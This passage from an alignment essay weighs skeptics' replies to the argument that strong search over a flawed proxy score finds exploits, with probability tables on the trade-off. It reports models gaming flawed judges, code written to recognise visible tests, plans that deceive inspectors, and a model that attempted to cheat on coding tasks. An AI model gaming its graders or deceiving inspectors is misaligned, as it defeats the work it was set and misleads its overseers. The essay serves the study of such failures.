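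Turner answered a similar point by saying that someone who likes mocha is not searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. He accepts that a superintelligence with the wrong values could be fatal, but considers this a separate problem from the optimizer's curse. The distinction is reasonable if the question is what the agent is trying to do. It matters less for the objection from limited search, because if the agent ranks plans by its own understanding of diamonds, that ranking can serve as the proxy score U, whether or not the agent thinks of it as a score. Turner would reply that a value usually has no numerical output to maximize. It consists of many small influences on decisions, each active only in some situations, and a person who lost one of the thousands that make up a love of candy would still love candy. The model of n scored candidates does not apply to an agent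 built entirely in this way.

### Learned responses in place of search

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives the position a more technical form. A direct optimizer solves each problem when it arises. Faced with a situation x, it computes

y(x) = argmax R(x, y),

where R is the reward and the maximum is over responses y. A chess program that explores a tree of possible moves is the standard example. An amortized optimizer spends its effort in advance. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a function f_θ so that it reproduces successful solutions across a large set of examples, and the system then meets a new situation by computing f_θ(x) once. It does not compare any candidates.

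Extra computing power therefore affects the two kinds of optimizer differently. A direct optimizer can use it to explore more of the tree, and its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. In an amortized optimizer, according to Millidge, more computation produces a better model of the distribution of solutions in the training data. If that distribution gives little probability to unsafe outcomes, more computation should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that the system generalizes badly and gives those outcomes too much probability.

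This condition makes premise 5 explicitly conditional. It is plausible for a model that imitates a fixed set of human texts, but less so for reinforcement learning, where the system generates its own data. One reader made this point about Millidge's limiting case of infinite computation, arguing that developers would use the extra computation mostly to give the system more experience, which would include every outcome with enough exploration. In the experiments with flawed judges, the distribution of solutions came to consist largely of exploits because the judges had accepted them.

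Millidge also expects systems to mix search with learned judgement. AlphaGo, the Go program, used learned judgements to guide a tree search, and people act on habit most of the time but plan when a problem is new and important. He thinks advanced AI will probably be mainly amortized, because planning in an open-ended world takes so much computation, but he says he is highly uncertain. He adds that search might arise inside a learned function, or across several steps if a model can write notes to itself. At the time, he regarded step-by-step reasoning in language models as a very basic form of planning. This kind of multi-step reasoning has since become common, with reasoning models writing long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

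In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) makes a similar argument informally. She points out that always choosing the action with the highest expected utility is computationally intractable, so every real system with goals is what she calls a pseudo-agent. Some pseudo-agents might come alarmingly close to maximizing, such as a heating system that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Others might consist of a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules that together keep a house tidy. Since nothing in such a system optimizes for tidiness, she sees no reason to expect it to find strange new ways to keep the house tidy.

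Grace also thinks that customers may prefer weaker agents. If a near-maximizer does damage whenever its user gets the goal slightly wrong, the most profitable system will stop well short of maximizing. Employers, she notes, often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI system working to make Walmart profitable might plan strategy and forecast sales without considering the use of nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because nobody designed it to behave like that.

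Her argument is effective against the assumption that any system with a goal will pursue it by every available means. It has little bearing on how many options a pseudo-agent considers, since a system can fall far short of maximizing and still compare a million plans. A rule that involves no search can also be harmful, as with "If the tests are visible, write code that recognizes them," which has the form she describes.

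Grace also discusses how closely AI systems learn what people want. Yudkowsky had claimed that human values are fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could ruin the result. Grace replies that one could call faces fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. She shows eight generated faces that she did not handpick, and all of them look normal.

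This is some evidence that a learned distribution can have a small p. Eight clean samples alone are compatible with a p of 30%, but her wider experience suggests that p is much lower. However, the faces are ordinary draws from a generator. The relevant comparison would be a search for the image that a face detector scores highest, and its result would depend on the detector's errors as well as on the generator.

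### Which premises the skeptics use

In the following table, "defended" means that the author gives a reason for the condition, and "assumed" means that the author relies on it without giving one. "Denied" means that the author allows for systems that violate the condition. "Absent" means that the condition does not come up in the passages discussed here, though the author may address it elsewhere. The five positions do not cover everyone who doubts the argument from extreme solutions.

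| Position | Light-tailed error | Independent error | Independent draws | Rare exploits | Small number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Absent | Absent | Denied | Absent | Defended |
| Commenter with the tuned generator | Absent | Absent | Assumed | Defended | Absent |
| Turner | Absent | Absent | Denied | Defended | Defended |
| Millidge | Absent | Absent | Absent | Assumed | Defended |
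| Grace | Absent | Absent | Absent | Defended | Absent |

Nobody in the table defends light tails or independent error, the conditions that most of the theorems are about. Turner comes closest when he says that the plans he considers involve fairly small upward errors. But that is premise 5, the claim that large errors are rare among his proposals, and he doesn't discuss how quickly the probability of even larger errors falls. The bad mood in his example is the sort of error that could be independent of true value, but he draws no conclusion from this.

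Skeptics give different reasons for thinking that the number of candidates, n, will be small. Shah and Millidge point to the resources that search requires. Turner argues that an agent has its own reasons to rule out large parts of the search space. He also expects inputs that fool the grader to cause only mild trouble for agents that choose from a small set of actions, but more serious trouble if an action can be three paragraphs of English. Grace argues only that complete maximization is impossible, which places no useful limit on n.

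The skeptics therefore mainly argue that exploits are rare. Their case is much closer to the sufficient argument that ignores tails and requires np to be small than to the other one. A proof that reward models have heavy-tailed errors would not change most of these skeptics' minds. Evidence that trained models often propose exploits, or that they search extensively, would challenge their case more directly.

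### Does training itself select for high scores?

A model that has learned to answer "{" because a flawed judge accepts that answer does not search when it responds. Any search took place during training. Someone who denies premise 1 for a finished system therefore has to say whether the premise is true of the training process that produced the system.

In the forum post that introduced their theorems, Thomas and Kwa treated optimization as conditioning on a score above some threshold. They advised anyone planning to align an AI by training it on feedback to have a reason why training would differ from such conditioning in some important way.

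Turner objected that training and conditioning are generally different, and that there was no reason to make conditioning the default. Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps and favours some solutions over others that score equally well, as the post had acknowledged. Turner questioned why developers should have to show that these tendencies help. In his own essays, he describes reward as shaping a network's habits of thought. A system rewarded for touching diamonds during training may come to pursue diamonds, and need not pursue reward.

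Kwa replied that the tendencies exist but do not automatically favour true value (V) over error (X). If developers train only on the proxy score, they would have to engineer the procedure to produce high V rather than high X. He cited experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which reinforcement learning and selection from samples showed the same relative rates of useful optimization and overoptimization. He concluded that the natural starting assumption is that training does about as well as conditioning. He was enthusiastic about finding methods that do better, and thought he and Turner agreed that developers who understood these tendencies might succeed. But he asked why a system that writes alignment proposals for human judges should come to value accurate proposals rather than misleading ones.

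Later experiments support Turner's claim that the two processes differ. But in the runs with flawed judges, conditioning on acceptance would have been safer than training, because training made the winning pattern far more common than it was among the answers the judges accepted at the start.

Another reader gave a different reason why training and conditioning might give different results. Suppose judges rate research partly by its source and mark down anything written by a machine. A machine-written paper that still gets a high rating must have something that makes up for the penalty, so it will differ from the human papers that usually get high ratings. The relationship between ratings and quality seen in human papers may then not hold for it. The error in the ratings would depend on a paper's source, and the developer could not discover this by studying highly rated human papers.

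### Is a safe search too weak to be useful?

The main reply to all these positions is that hard tasks need powerful search. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue that paraphrases a real conversation with Wentworth, describes an imaginary list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, and most of those would do it in ways that are bad for people.

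Wentworth's argument is based on how much information it takes to specify a plan. Each additional bit halves the share of plans that fit. "Pursue the goal and gather whatever helps" is a short specification, but human values are complicated and take many bits to specify. If respecting human values takes 20 more bits than ignoring them, only about one working plan in a million respects them. He emphasizes that this is true whether an agent carries out the plans or a system only prints them. People who picture an AI system offering 100 plans, half of them reasonable, underestimate how rare good plans are. On this view, a search too weak to reach the harmful plans would hardly ever reach a plan that works.

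The conclusion doesn't follow from the difficulty of the task alone. Suppose that each independent draw is a genuine solution with probability s and an exploit with probability p, that both are rare, and that the system chooses an exploit whenever it finds one. A search of n candidates returns a genuine solution if it finds at least one and finds no exploits, which has a probability of about

e^(−np) · (1 − e^(−ns)).

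The best value of this expression depends only on the ratio s/p. If a task becomes harder and both probabilities fall tenfold, the developer needs ten times as many candidates but can expect the same results.

| Genuine solutions per exploit | Best chance of a genuine solution at any n | Chance of an exploit at that n | Chance of a genuine solution if the chance of an exploit is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
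| 0.1 | 4% | 61% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.7% | 99% |

The rejoinder is correct if genuine solutions are about as rare as exploits. In that case, a search short enough to keep the risk of an exploit at 1% succeeds only about 1% of the time. But if genuine solutions are a thousand times as common as exploits, a search with the same risk almost always succeeds. Wentworth's argument therefore depends on the ratio of genuine solutions to exploits, which his count of bits is meant to establish.

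That count applies to all possible plans, while a real system draws from a learned distribution. A model trained on human writing will propose drug trials far more often than seizures of power, because the people whose plans it learned from cared about human values. The training data have therefore supplied many of the bits that Wentworth says are missing. His best reply would be that plans like the existing ones have not cured cancer. Millidge similarly argues that if a language model is asked for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI, a more accurate model would only better imitate present-day speculation about such a book, because the training data do not contain one. To solve problems that people have not solved, developers have to move the system away from the human distribution, and how this affects the ratio is uncertain.

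A reply to the dialogue, apparently by Richard Ngo, who had debated these questions with Yudkowsky, applies the argument to tasks other than curing cancer. The argument plainly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, and he guesses that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. He is willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure in every case, so its defenders need to explain why curing cancer is more like conquest than like chess. Some readers suggest that danger begins when a task is both hard and entangled with the real world. Ngo asks why it should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. He wants to know how agentic the first system capable of each task would have to be.

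The chess case shows that the ratio depends on which actions are available to the system. A chess program chooses among legal moves, and no legal move tampers with the opponent, so p is zero however long the program searches. Other readers pointed out that a general system given the same task could drug the grandmaster or seize extra computers. Widening the set of available actions adds exploits, even though the chess problem is no harder. Developers can therefore improve the ratio by restricting what a system can do when the task permits it, which is much more feasible for finding a proof than for founding a company.

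Inspection can also improve the ratio of genuine solutions to exploits. An inspector that catches 99 exploits in 100 and passes every genuine solution raises the ratio a hundredfold. If there are equal numbers of each to begin with, the best chance of a genuine solution rises from 25% to 95%. One objection in the dialogue is that the inspector may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly. Another is that a system trained to produce reasonable-looking plans might produce ones that deceive the inspector, who would then miss far more than one exploit in 100.

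Turner imagines Nate Soares of MIRI making a version of the rejoinder, in which even an agent that starts out valuing diamonds becomes smarter in a way that looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring the optimizer's curse back. Turner replies that an agent that values diamonds does not want to become "smart" in a way that leads it to delude itself, and will avoid this if it can foresee the result. In terms of the table, he expects the agent to keep p low as its search grows. But another participant argued that however an AI system thinks, the plans it carries out must be very strongly selected to be useful. We then need some reason to believe that the selection favours good outcomes. Turner's reason is that the agent already has good values, but training on a flawed score would have had to produce them.

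Few people have measured the ratio of exploits to genuine solutions, though measurements would help more than further argument about the space of plans. METR's figures suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat every time on some long coding tasks. If most of those attempts would have earned a high score, exploits were probably more common than genuine solutions on those tasks, and no choice of n would have made the search both safe and useful.
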